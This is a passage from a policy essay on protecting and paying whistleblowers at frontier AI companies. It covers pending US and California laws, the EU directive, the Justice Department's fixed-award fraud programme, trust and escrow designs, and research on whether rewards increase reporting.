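Retaliation is hard to prove when the employer offers another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. California presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can rebut the presumption. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in the federal bill.

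Their other proposals would help people before a case ends. A court could order a company to keep an employee in the job during the dispute. Foreign employees, many of whom need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States, could get permission to stay and work for up to two years if retaliation put their visas at risk. Companies could no longer use confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements that someone might reasonably read as forbidding a protected report. The bill already prevents companies from enforcing such agreements against a person who reports, but that doesn't help an employee who believes the agreement and stays silent.

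Gitau and colleagues would also add fines and criminal penalties for retaliation. Their most ambitious proposal is to protect people who go public when official channels have failed, when the danger is serious and imminent, or when they reasonably believe that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. They acknowledge that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. The proposal is close to the fourth principle in the "Right to Warn" letter.

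### Progress in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a ban on retaliation, though supporters present it as something that could pass quickly. Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. According to his office, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page last updated in June 2026, lists no further action.

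In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports. This procedure lets the Senate skip its normal steps, but one senator's objection can stop it. Earlier that month Senator Rand Paul had blocked a different AI bill this way, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That bill would have required developers to build an emergency shutdown into advanced models. Grassley's bill had not become law by 5 November.

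In June 2026 two US House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 113 copies much of the Senate bill's ban on retaliation. It omits the Senate bill's mention of security vulnerabilities but adds protection for the kinds of disclosure that federal employees may make.

That change could close several of the gaps. The federal employee law covers violations of "any law", which Gitau and colleagues read as including state law, and it covers substantial and specific dangers without the condition about the employer's response. It also protects people who refuse illegal orders. But Congress wrote those rules for civil servants, so courts would have to work out how they apply to a private AI company.

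*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, contains the rules for the most powerful models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists nine sections of the act, none of which deals with whistleblowers. The act would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Congress could therefore create the penalties that a percentage award depends on while leaving insiders without federal protection, whereas supporters of protection expect it to come first.

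### Rules in California and Europe

California and the European Union already have laws that provide some of these protections. California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, applies across industries. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, added rules for AI developers when it took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, and the version adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date.

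| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Does it protect going public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers the employer mishandles, weak security around advanced AI | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of federal, state or local law | No |
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | No |
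| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others with a work-related connection | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes, under certain conditions |

Neither California law would protect everyone at a frontier developer who sees something dangerous. Suppose a product engineer finds that a model can help people make a biological weapon, and the company has broken no law. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply because nothing illegal has happened. SB 53 covers such dangers but protects only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer could tell a colleague on the safety team, who would be protected when reporting it, but would risk retaliation by reporting it directly to the state's Attorney General.

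SB 53 also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model in Bullock and Arnold's example, which could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, would not meet that threshold unless it also endangered enough people. But unlike the federal bill, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates.

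The FRONTIER Act could weaken these protections indirectly. Trahan's office said in July that the act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and named SB 53 as a target. Whistleblower protection isn't on that list, but if SB 53's transparency duties lapsed, employees would have no breaches of them to report, and the law would protect only reports about catastrophic dangers. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a revised summary from Trahan's office in November, the act would let more protective state laws stand.

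The EU protects only reports about breaches of law, much as section 1102.5 does. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may be a breach. The directive also shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which must justify its action once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm. People may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. However, national courts enforce these rights, so the directive offers little to an engineer whose job is in San Francisco.

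None of the four laws promises a reward. The directive lets EU countries give whistleblowers financial help during legal proceedings, which reduces the cost of reporting without paying for the information.

### The objections to paying for tips

Britain's financial regulators made the best-known official case against rewards. In July 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority sent Parliament a note called *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, based on a study of the American programmes. They found no empirical evidence that payment increased the number or quality of reports. They also thought a reward system would be complex and expensive to run, and would benefit only a few people.

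The SEC's programme was only a few years old at the time, so the regulators had little evidence to judge it by. The British government has since accepted rewards in another field, tax. In November 2025 HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, opened a scheme that pays 15% to 30% of the extra tax it collects when a tip brings in at least £1.5 million. A percentage award suits tax because a successful tip brings in money that can fund the award.

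The regulators worried that rewards would attract opportunists who pass on rumours. Supporters reply that a bad tip earns nothing, but the SEC's staff still have to read it. Sending a tip takes almost no effort, so people may send one even when the chance of an award is tiny. An AI programme could limit the problem by accepting tips only from insiders, who are far fewer than the people who can write to the SEC, but it would then lose tips from outside analysts, which the SEC accepts.

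Paying witnesses may also make them less credible. If a case went to court, the company's lawyers would tell the jury how much the witness stood to gain. Supporters of rewards can answer that prosecutors already rely on criminals who testify in return for shorter sentences, and that an insider's documents matter more than their character. Birkenfeld had taken part in the UBS scheme, and the IRS still found his information valuable. This answer works well when an AI company has falsified a test result, because investigators can compare the published figure with the original logs. It is weaker when the dispute is about whether a safeguard was good enough, because the authority then has to rely partly on the insider's judgement, which a large reward gives people a reason to doubt.

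Companies worry that rewards will tempt staff to save their evidence for an outside authority instead of telling a manager. The SEC pays a higher percentage to employees who use internal channels. If they report internally first and contact the SEC within 120 days, it also treats them as having reported on the earlier date. An AI programme could copy both rules. But a company might plan to release a dangerous model next week, so the programme would also have to let people go straight to the authority in an emergency. Protection without payment avoids the financial temptation, although the federal bill doesn't require anyone to report internally either.

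The last objection is that rewards would encourage employees to take trade secrets. An AI company's model weights and training methods are worth far more than most stolen documents, and an insider hoping for an award has a reason to copy more than the report needs. Supporters can reply that reward programmes pay for confidential tips to an authority, which gives insiders a reason to avoid the press. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An insider who hands over trade secrets to prove that a lawful model is dangerous may not be protected, with or without a reward.

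## The case for fixed payments from money set aside beforehand

An insider who wants a reward has to hand over the evidence first, because nobody can tell what it is worth without reading it. After reading it, the payer has what it wanted and less reason to pay. By then the insider has already taken the risk that the employer will trace the report. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent, meaning that the payer has good reason to make it and later good reason to break it. A ban on retaliation doesn't help, because it binds the employer and not the payer.

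Fixed awards from money set aside beforehand are meant to make the payer's promise easier to believe. They would usually be smaller than a large percentage award, so the case for them depends on how much insiders value reliability. The earlier example suggests that insiders should value it highly. It assumed an insider with $500,000 in savings who feels every doubling of wealth as an equal gain. To that person, a 90% chance of $300,000 is worth about $263,000, compared with about $195,000 for a 30% chance of $1 million, even though the smaller award has a lower average payout.

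The speed of payment matters too. Under the earlier assumptions of a 30% chance of being paid and a five-year wait, an award would have to be about $8.3 million to offset the certain loss of Kokotajlo's equity. If the payer kept its promise nine times out of ten and paid within a year, about $2 million would be enough.

A fixed award also doesn't have to come out of a penalty. In principle, a fund could pay someone who reports a dangerous model even if no one has broken the law, but that depends on which event triggers payment.

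### Why a reputation for paying may not be enough

A payer that breaks its promise may find that nobody trusts it next time. Suppose it expects *n* more useful tips during the period it cares about, and each is worth *V* to it after paying the reward. If a refusal scares away a fraction *q* of those tips, the payer loses *n* × *q* × *V* by refusing and saves the reward *R*. Self-interest alone will make it pay only if

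**n × q × V > R**

Bug bounties easily meet this condition. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in about three years, or roughly 140 a year. Suppose each report brings OpenAI a net gain equal to the bounty, and the company looks only two years ahead, when it would expect about 280 reports. If cheating one researcher drove away 5% of those reports, OpenAI would lose 14 times what it saved.

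OpenAI has paid some researchers more than it had promised. When it raised its bounties in November 2026, it applied the new ranges to reports it hadn't yet rewarded, according to Help Net Security. It also topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days and added a loyalty scheme with larger bonuses at higher tiers. The researchers whose bounties were increased had already submitted their findings, so OpenAI had little to gain from the extra money except the chance of more reports from them.

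AI safety tips would probably be much rarer. Suppose a programme receives one good tip every four years, and the official in charge expects to stay for two. On average, that official can expect half a tip. If each tip is again worth one reward more than the programme pays for it, refusing to pay a reward loses at most half as much as it saves, even if every insider hears about the refusal. Many wouldn't hear, because confidentiality hides refusals as well as names, and the person refused probably has no second secret to withhold.

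The result changes if the payer values the information highly. If a tip is worth ten times the reward, the payer gains nine times the reward from each tip, and expecting just half a tip is enough to make paying worthwhile. An insider therefore has to guess how much the payer cares about AI safety and whether the next person in charge will care as much.

The insider can't learn much from a short record. If a programme has paid all of its first three claimants, someone who began by treating every payment rate as equally likely should put the chance of a fourth payment at only 80%. A government department could gain some trust from the records of its other reward programmes, but a new private fund would have no record.

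### The Justice Department's fixed awards for fraud tips

The nearest existing model is the US Justice Department's Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP), announced on 20 October 2026. It offers $10,000 to $30,000 for original information that leads to criminal charges. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026), the department can pay once it has obtained and unsealed an indictment or another charging document. The case doesn't have to produce a conviction or a fine, and a tip about a failed fraud can qualify.

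The Justice Department's programme does not cover AI safety. The department's press release, reproduced in Eurasia Review's *Justice Department Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program To Combat Fraud*, lists federal health care offences and fraud against programmes run by the Small Business Administration or the departments of Education, Labor, War, Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Veterans Affairs, and Housing and Urban Development.

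Within health care, the department gives priority to hospices, home health care, day care and special services. It could later add other kinds of fraud, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026). An AI insider might qualify today for reporting that a developer had cheated a federal health programme, but not for reporting a dangerous model.

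Tipsters must come forward voluntarily, put truthful and complete information in writing, and cooperate with the department. Those who "meaningfully participated" in the crime get nothing, though the department may make an exception for someone with a minimal role. Anonymous tipsters need a lawyer. The department can pay several people in one case if each qualifies independently. It can refuse to pay someone just for sending the tip through the wrong channel.

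WHIP also generally excludes information that compliance and internal audit staff learn through their work, until 120 days after they have reported it internally. Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions* (2026) notes an exception for preventing certain imminent harms. Copying this rule could cause trouble for an AI programme, because the people who test models for dangerous abilities might count as compliance staff, and a company could make several model releases in four months.

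The Treasury is committing $25 million to the programme, which has an initial term of three years. That would pay for about 830 awards at the top rate or 2,500 at the bottom, which is roughly 280 to 830 a year. The real number may be lower, because National Law Review's *DOJ Fraud Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Fast-Track Payments* describes the money as support for the programme's "implementation", which could include administration. A similar fund could replace losses of $1.7 million each, the low estimate for Kokotajlo's equity, for only 14 people.

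The department argues that paying early gives whistleblowers more certainty about the amount and timing. They can also still seek larger awards from other programmes if the case later brings in a large penalty. But awards are at the department's sole discretion, so a tipster who meets every published condition can still receive nothing, and its decisions are "neither appealable nor subject to judicial review". Crowell & Moring write of "the certainty of a minimum award", though they also describe the awards as entirely discretionary.

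When President Donald Trump announced the programme, he described much more generous terms. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* reports that he promised 1% of the fraud reported, with no upper limit and no need for criminal charges. He would decide who deserved the money, and they would get it "immediately". Hindustan Times' *Trump and Vance announce $25M whistleblower program* quotes him calling this "binding arbitration". The White House's version required a tip to lead to a conviction or a significant enforcement action.

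Trump's 1% commission falls within the department's published range only for frauds between $1 million and $3 million. A tipster who reported a $100 billion fraud, an example that came up at the announcement, would earn $1 billion under Trump's version, which is 40 times the whole fund, but at most $30,000 under the published terms.

The first recipient the White House named was Nick Shirley, a YouTuber whose video alleged fraud at childcare centres in Minnesota. He had posted it the year before, when WHIP didn't exist, so the offer can't have prompted it. Inspectors reported that the centres were operating as expected, though a woman who the White House says appeared in the video later pleaded guilty to fraud. The payment is also hard to confirm. IBTimes UK's *Trump, Vance Offer Americans Potential Cash Rewards for Reporting Fraud* reports that he received a $10,000 cheque at the event,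 while Hindustan Times' *Trump launches $25 million whistleblower program offering up to $30,000* reports that journalists present didn't see anyone give him one.

The department's older Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program, which began in August 2024, pays a percentage of forfeited assets and is also discretionary. The National Whistleblower Center's *DOJ Announces New Whistleblower Program* (2024) quotes the group's chairman, Stephen Kohn, arguing that rewards must be enforceable and "not left to the whims of political officials". He claimed that all earlier discretionary programmes had failed and predicted that this one would too. Kohn's law firm represents whistleblowers, so he has an interest in mandatory awards. His objection also applies to WHIP. Paying sooner makes a reward more valuable to those who get it, but the department can still refuse to pay.

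### Putting the money out of the payer's reach

Setting money aside removes one reason to refuse payment, which is wanting to spend the money on something else. Congress can create a dedicated fund by law, as it did for the SEC. Chandra Law's *Whistleblower Program of the U.S. Department of Justice* notes that the department's corporate programme has no such fund and suggests that this may affect payments. WHIP has money but relies on the department's general power to offer rewards, and Congress hasn't ordered the department to pay anybody.

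A statutory fund protects the money from an agency's yearly budget decisions. A later Congress could still empty the fund, and the agency would still decide which tips earned an award. To bind the agency, the law would also have to make payment mandatory once an insider met the conditions.

Private sponsors could use escrow, in which a neutral third party holds money and releases it when an agreed event occurs. This protects an insider against a sponsor who changes their mind or goes bankrupt. It works best with a simple trigger, such as a regulator publicly opening an investigation, because an escrow agent won't judge whether a model was dangerous. If the sponsor and the insider disagree about whether the event has happened, the agent will probably hold the money until they settle or a court decides.

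An irrevocable trust suits a standing offer better, because it can exist before anyone knows who will report. The sponsor gives up the money for good, and trustees have a legal duty to spend it according to the trust's terms. A sponsor who later became friendly with an AI company couldn't cancel the awards. But the trustees could still turn down a claim. If the trust is charitable, a state attorney general usually enforces it, and an insider whose claim was rejected may have no right to sue.

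The terms should also settle what happens to money that nobody claims. If it returns to the sponsor, the sponsor gains whenever a claim is refused. If the trustees can spend it on research they like, they also have a reason to refuse claims. Keeping it in the fund for later whistleblowers removes most of that incentive. A limited fund also has to reserve the full award as soon as someone files a serious claim. Otherwise a $25 million trust that pays $2 million per report could promise a thirteenth person an award it can't pay in full.

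### Deciding whether a safety report was right

Even a fully funded trust needs someone to decide which reports deserve payment. WHIP relies largely on prosecutors' decisions to file charges, but there is no such test for reports about lawful conduct. In Bullock and Arnold's imaginary case, documents could show that the company misrepresented its test results, but competent researchers might disagree about whether its safeguards were too weak.

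A successful warning is harder to judge, because if the company delays the release and fixes the problem, nobody will learn whether the original model would have caused harm. A fund that paid only for warnings that later came true would give nothing to people whose warnings prevented harm, and it would make its awards only after a disaster.

The published criteria could ask narrower questions instead. A fund might pay for authentic, previously unknown evidence that a company had:

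- altered the result of a safety test, or released a model without a test it had promised
- hidden a serious incident from its board or a regulator
- left a leading model's weights open to theft

None of these conditions requires a forecast, but they would leave out an insider with a strong argument that a carefully tested model is still too dangerous. The sponsor could cover that person by paying for any report based on a reasonable belief, similar to the reports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect. The fund would then pay for some honest mistakes, and people would have more reason to present a weak suspicion as a serious danger.

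Clear criteria also make a promise easier to enforce. Under ordinary US contract law, a public offer of a reward can become binding once someone does what it asks, but a sponsor that keeps sole discretion over payment has promised very little. A right of appeal also helps with enforcement, provided that the fund has to give written reasons and the appeal body can order payment. A judge can check whether the fund ignored evidence that a company changed a test score, but it is much harder to review a finding that a report didn't make "an important contribution to safety". Appeals take time, though, which reduces the value of the award.

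The terms must also stay fixed. The Department of Justice's guidance for its corporate programme allows changes during the three-year pilot. An insider may spend months gathering courage and finding a lawyer, so a credible offer would guarantee the terms in force on the day they report.

An independent adjudicator would keep the payer from deciding whether it owes a reward. The adjudicator could be a retired judge sitting with technical experts, all serving fixed terms for fees that don't depend on how many claims they approve. Suitable experts would be hard to find because the field is small and many researchers have worked for a frontier developer or hope to. A private adjudicator also couldn't force a company to produce its records. METR saw OpenAI's internal records after the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI agreed. Without such permission, the adjudicator would have to rely on what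 the insider brought out, which could encourage people to copy more documents.

### Paying early and covering losses

A fund can make the insider less dependent on the final judgement by paying part of the award early. It might pay $200,000 of a $2 million award once experts confirm that the documents are authentic and new, and the rest if the adjudicator upholds the report. The insider would have to return the first payment only if they had lied. That payment would help with rent and legal bills during the wait, and would leave the payer with less to withhold.

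WHIP pays when charges become public, but the Justice Department controls whether to bring charges and plays a large part in deciding when to unseal them, so it normally can't owe a tipster anything until it has acted. A milestone that someone else controls, such as an outside expert's confirmation, would bind the payer more tightly.

Paying early also means paying for more mistakes. Crowell & Moring point out that prosecutors need only probable cause to file charges, so the government may reward a tip in a case it later loses. They also worry that tipsters will exaggerate to get someone charged. WHIP tries to discourage this by threatening to ban people who send frivolous tips. A ban would do little to deter an AI insider who expects to report only once, so an AI fund would need some other penalty for lying.

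Covering an insider's losses avoids much of the argument over who was right, because the fund would decide whether the insider reported in good faith and lost money as a result. Legal costs are the easiest to cover, because the fund can pay a lawyer's bills as they arrive, long before anyone rules on the safety question. An insider who expects this support faces a lower personal cost *C*, even if the fund never pays a reward.

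Lost equity is harder to insure. Shares in a private company have no daily market price, so the fund would have to rely on an estimate. The company may also give another reason for dismissing someone, so the adjudicator would have to decide what caused the loss. Kokotajlo ultimately kept his shares, so a fund that had already compensated him would have needed a right to recover the money. It would need the same right if an insider later won back pay in court.

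*ai and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes matching 50% of what whistleblowers lose. It argues that even people with strong principles may care about $500,000 they had expected to spend on retirement, a house or their children's schooling. If OpenAI had taken Kokotajlo's equity, worth $1.7 million on the low estimate, he would have received $850,000. Because whistleblowers would still bear half the loss, nobody could profit from a false report through the matching payment alone. But the payment would be too little for some honest people, such as engineers who can't afford to lose even $850,000.

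### Private and company-run schemes

No private fund, prize or company programme appears to pay AI insiders for reporting safety concerns. A donor could be supporting someone quietly, but other insiders can't respond to an offer they don't know about.

Existing private help is mostly advice and free legal work. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and represented the "Right to Warn" group without charge. AIWI directs insiders to lawyers who work on similar terms. A project seeking donations on Manifund would write a guide for whistleblowers and compile lists of journalists and YouTubers they could contact, but it doesn't offer to pay for reports.

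*Extinction Bounties* proposes much larger rewards, but they would come from fines rather than a fund set up beforehand. The first person to expose a violation would receive the entire fine, and insurers would pay if a developer couldn't keep to the rules. Giving away the entire fine breaks Beri and Baker's rule that the reward must be smaller than the sanction, so a company could stage a violation and secretly recover the whole fine. Since only the first report earns anything, employees would also have a reason to report before checking their evidence.

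AI companies could fund rewards themselves, and OpenAI already pays outsiders for reporting product faults. Its base bounty for a critical vulnerability goes up to $30,000, the same as WHIP's highest award, and exceptional findings can earn $100,000 before bonuses. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, though the company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risks. OpenAI's own teams review the submissions. This is tolerable for a product fault, because a researcher can demonstrate the fault again, but few employees would trust the company to judge evidence of its own misconduct.

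Internal reporting has a similar weakness. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a complaint became a dispute. If that team also controlled the rewards, approving one could weaken the company's defence.

A frontier developer could avoid this by giving money to an irrevocable trust with outside trustees and an independent adjudicator. A company that believed its safety practices were sound would expect few payouts, whereas the same offer would be expensive for a company with more to hide. Making the offer might therefore reassure regulators, unless the company drafted the criteria so narrowly that the trust never had to pay. No frontier developer appears to have tried this.

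### Legal risks for a private payer

Most AI insiders have signed confidentiality agreements. In the United States, someone who knows about a contract and deliberately persuades a party to break it can be liable for the resulting damage. A donor who advertises $2 million for internal safety records would struggle to deny knowing about the agreements. The offer has to be public to influence insiders, and a company's lawyers would use it as evidence. The donor could reply that courts shouldn't enforce a contract that conceals wrongdoing from the authorities. That defence is stronger if the insider goes to a regulator than if the donor collects the records.

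Trade secret law creates a further risk for a donor who pays for disclosures. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, bribing someone or persuading them to breach a duty of secrecy is an improper way to obtain a secret. The Act gives insiders immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers, but that immunity doesn't clearly cover the donor.

A private fund could lower both risks by never handling the evidence. The insider would report to an authority through a lawyer, who would then confirm to the fund that the report met its conditions. But an adjudicator who can't read the report has to trust the lawyer's description of it, which weakens the independent check meant to make the promise credible.

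An insider can also lose their job over contact with a private organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with "a third-party AI safety organization". OpenAI said they had broken its policies by mishandling sensitive information. The article mentions no payment, but if the researchers had been paid, OpenAI could have presented the disclosure as a sale.

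Paying an insider becomes riskier if they later testify. Federal law makes it a crime to give a witness anything of value because of their testimony under oath, with exceptions for costs such as travel and the reasonable value of lost time. The ban covers testimony to congressional committees and federal agencies as well as courts. A fund would be safer if it set the amount before the insider testified and paid it whatever the insider then said. Making the award depend on a guilty verdict would settle the argument over whether the report was right, but it would give the insider a financial stake in their own testimony.

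## Whether money changes who reports

Every reward scheme is based on the assumption that money will persuade some people who would otherwise keep quiet to report. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI researchers. The evidence comes from famous whistleblowers, drug companies, corporate fraud, and students who played a laboratory game for a few dollars.

### The motives of famous whistleblowers

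Beri and Baker picked 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they read interviews and news reports and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and the apparent motives.

At least 26 of the 30 people (87%) had a moral motive, and eight (27%) had a financial one. At least ten held a grudge. Beri and Baker found only one person, Harry Markopolos, who may have acted for money alone. He reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme but didn't work for Madoff.

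Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered career damage. The ranges allow for cases with missing information. Beri and Baker also looked for worries each person had to overcome before reporting.

| Worry | Cases where it was present | Cases where it was absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
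| That nobody would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |

At least 40% of these people doubted that anyone would act, and the share rises to 12 out of 17 among cases with enough evidence. Offering money does little to ease this doubt, because an insider who expects the authority to ignore a report also expects no reward.

The 27% figure for financial motives probably understates the effect money could have, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal channel that could have paid them. Peter Rost, Walter Tamosaitis and David Franklin brought claims under the False Claims Act, and John Barnett filed a complaint about retaliation. Many of the others had no such channel. The oldest cases predate 1986, when Congress increased the rewards under the False Claims Act, and the SEC's programme began decades later. In 43% of the cases the wrongdoer was a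 government body, most often an intelligence agency, and those agencies don't usually pay fines that a whistleblower could share.

The sample also has the same bias as the public AI cases, since it includes only people whose reports succeeded and became well known. Suppose 100 employees learn about a fraud. Ten report it for moral reasons, and another 30 would report it for $1 million. Without the reward, a researcher who studies the case later will find ten whistleblowers with moral motives and none with financial ones, even though the reward would have quadrupled the number of reports. Beri and Baker tried to reduce this problem by recording what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but they found too little to publish as separate data.

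The sample is also small. Even if it were unbiased, eight out of 30 cases would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

### What people say after collecting a reward

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed people who could receive a reward for reporting. They identified 42 whistleblowers in 17 qui tam cases that drug manufacturers settled between 2001 and 2009, and 26 agreed to be interviewed. Twenty-two of the 26 had worked for the company they reported.

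All 26 whistleblowers had received money. After lawyers' fees and taxes, the amounts ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Yet they all said the reward had not motivated them to take part in the lawsuit. Eleven spoke of integrity, seven of public safety and seven of justice. Five wanted to protect themselves in case investigators discovered the fraud and blamed them for it.

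Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that people have a reason to give noble motives to an interviewer. Even if the answers were honest, the money could still have mattered. Only six of the 26 had set out to bring a qui tam case. The others came to it after family or friends encouraged them, or after they had hired a lawyer for another reason, such as an employment dispute. Lawyers in these cases commonly work for a share of the award, so the reward can turn a complaint into a lawsuit even if the client has never thought about the money.

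The interviewees also talked about colleagues who had seen the same conduct and stayed silent. They thought most of these colleagues had personal or family reasons for not risking their jobs. This evidence is second-hand, but it concerns the people a reward is meant to reach.

One interviewee had been frightened by the drug in their case and didn't want to be responsible for a death. They doubted they would have been as brave if the product had been a diaper rash cream. If AI insiders feel the same way, those who fear a catastrophe may report it without a reward, while money could matter more to someone who knows about a less alarming violation, such as a skipped test on a model that is probably safe. A regulator would want to hear about both, because a company that skips tests may miss a dangerous model.

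The cases took an average of 4.9 years. Eighteen of the 22 insiders said the company had pressured them, at least eight described devastating financial consequences, and only two still worked in the pharmaceutical industry. Most of the group thought the money hadn't been worth what they went through, although 22 of the 26 still believed they had done something important. Everyone in the group had won, so people who lost or brought weaker cases probably had a worse time.

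### Whether more people report when the reward is larger

Researchers can't learn from interviews how many people would have reported without a reward. They have to compare places or periods where the reward differs.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) compared industries using 216 alleged frauds at large US companies, drawn from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

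Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to qui tam rewards, which are available more often in healthcare because the government provides so much of the industry's revenue. The successful qui tam whistleblowers in the sample collected $46.7 million on average.

Healthcare differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards, such as having many employees whose professions impose their own ethical duties. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for industry characteristics, but the percentages imply that healthcare made up only about a ninth of the cases, so the 41% probably represents around ten whistleblowers or fewer.

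Dyck and colleagues also looked for an effect from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans retaliation but offers no reward, and found none. This is only weak evidence against relying on protection alone. Their data ended two years after the law passed, and the Labor Department dismissed most of the early complaints under it, so employees had little reason to trust the law. A stronger law might have a larger effect.

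Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, have the best evidence on the size of rewards. They studied 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. During that period, three federal appeals courts made decisions that increased what a whistleblower could expect to earn, but only in the states under each court:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit stopped the Justice Department from vetoing a settlement in a case it had declined to join.
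- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let whistleblowers recover more than the damages in their original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

The decisions came at different times and applied in different places, so Dey and colleagues could compare the change in each affected area with the change elsewhere over the same period. The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The researchers found no drop in the other courts, which suggests that whistleblowers weren't just moving their cases to the more generous courts, though they have some choice about where to sue.

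The increase is real but modest. However, all of these whistleblowers could already earn a large reward before the decisions, whereas an AI insider with a safety concern is currently offered nothing. Going from zero to $1 million could have a much larger effect than a more generous settlement rule.

Companies might also commit fewer violations if they expect employees to report them. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, an economist named Lee estimates that state versions of the False Claims Act reduced the probability of accounting fraud at exposed companies by 7%, and that the SEC's programme had a similar effect. But the SEC's programme combined rewards with stronger protection from retaliation, so we can't tell from Lee's estimate for it how much the money contributed.

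British regulators told Parliament in 2014 that they had found no empirical evidence for rewards, though the healthcare comparison was already several years old. The research has since grown, and *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, a short survey of it by Spagnolo and Nyreröd, calls the evidence "rather encouraging".

### Crowding out

Court records can't show whether rewards discourage some people from reporting (crowding out), because those people leave no record. In a laboratory, researchers can observe everyone's decision.

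In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran an experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They divided most of the participants into small firms, each with a manager and two employees. The members of each firm first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. Six people in each session played the public. A manager could double the firm's shared earnings by breaking the law, which benefited the employees but cost each member of the public $1. Before learning what the manager had done, each employee said whether they would report a manager who broke the law.

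Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half the experimental conditions, the employee received a $5 reward for reporting and so gained $2.50 overall. Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face, and whether they knew the manager's conduct had cost them money.

Butler and colleagues found that rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the motives that came from expecting approval or disapproval. The prospect of being judged made employees more willing to report when the public knew about the harm, and less willing when it didn't.

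This second result matters for AI because the public usually can't see the harm that a safety report prevents. If an engineer's warning delays a popular product, customers notice the delay, but the danger remains abstract or secret, so the engineer might expect more disapproval than approval. It would help to offer a confidential channel and to publish enough about the danger afterwards for people to understand why the report mattered.

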